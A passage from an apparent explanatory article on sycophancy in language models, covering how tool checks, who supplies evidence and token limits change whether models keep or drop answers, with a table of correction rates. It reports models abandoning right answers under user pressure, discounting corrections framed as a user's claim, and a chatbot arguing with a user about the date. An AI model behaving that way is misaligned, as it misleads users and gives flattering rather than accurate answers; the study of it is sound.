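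The models may well treat their own answers differently from a student's work, so the limits are only illustrative, but they show why a seemingly small rate of yielding can matter for a very accurate model. None of these tests measured how often the same models keep their own wrong answers. Measuring that would require challenging those answers too, with and without evidence.

### Giving the model a way to check

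Unlike a user's insistence, the result of checking an answer with a calculator depends on whether the answer is right. If a model always adopts the result of a check, it is exactly as accurate as the check. In the example with 100 answers, a check that is right 95% of the time would raise the score from 80 to 95, and one that is right 70% of the time would lower it to 70. A simple program is close to perfect for arithmetic or for counting the letters in "blueberry", but a web search on a disputed subject may be less reliable than the model's first answer.

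Tools can also correct errors that more reasoning can't. If training left a model with a false or outdated belief, reasoning will often lead back to the same belief, but a search can provide new evidence. Gemini 3 accepted the year once its own search tool was on. A model also has to use the tool and give the result enough weight, though. Bing's chatbot quarreled with a user about the date even though it could search the web the whole time.

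A model seems to weigh evidence according to who appears to supply it. Ma and colleagues presented the same notes both as reference notes and as something the user thought.

| Model | Errors corrected: reference note | Errors corrected: user's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The gap was largest for Qwen3-8B on factual claims, where it corrected 81.2% of its errors when the text was presented as a reference note and 45.6% when the same text was presented as a user's opinion. This resembles Karpathy's experience with Gemini 3, although here both versions came in the user's message rather than from a tool. Some caution towards users is sensible, but these notes included the supporting material, which a model could have evaluated directly.

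Training for firmness can widen this gap. On numerical problems, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correction by 18.3 points when the worked solution came as a reference note, and by 53.2 points when it came as the user's claim. On factual claims, the two drops were about equal, so the widening isn't consistent. Where it does occur, the model may be less likely to correct a mistake when a user explains it than when a search engine returns the same explanation.

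A model without tools can check its own reasoning if it has enough tokens to finish. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B dropped 12.4% of its right answers when it completed its reply and 38.7% when it ran out of tokens. Harder questions probably produce longer replies, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference.

A developer could also combine tools with training by challenging a model's right and wrong answers in realistic proportions, letting it calculate or search before replying, and rewarding it for the accuracy of its final answer. This works for questions with a known answer. When a user challenges business advice or a reading of a poem, there is often no such answer to check against, so the reward has to come from raters again, and they may prefer agreement.
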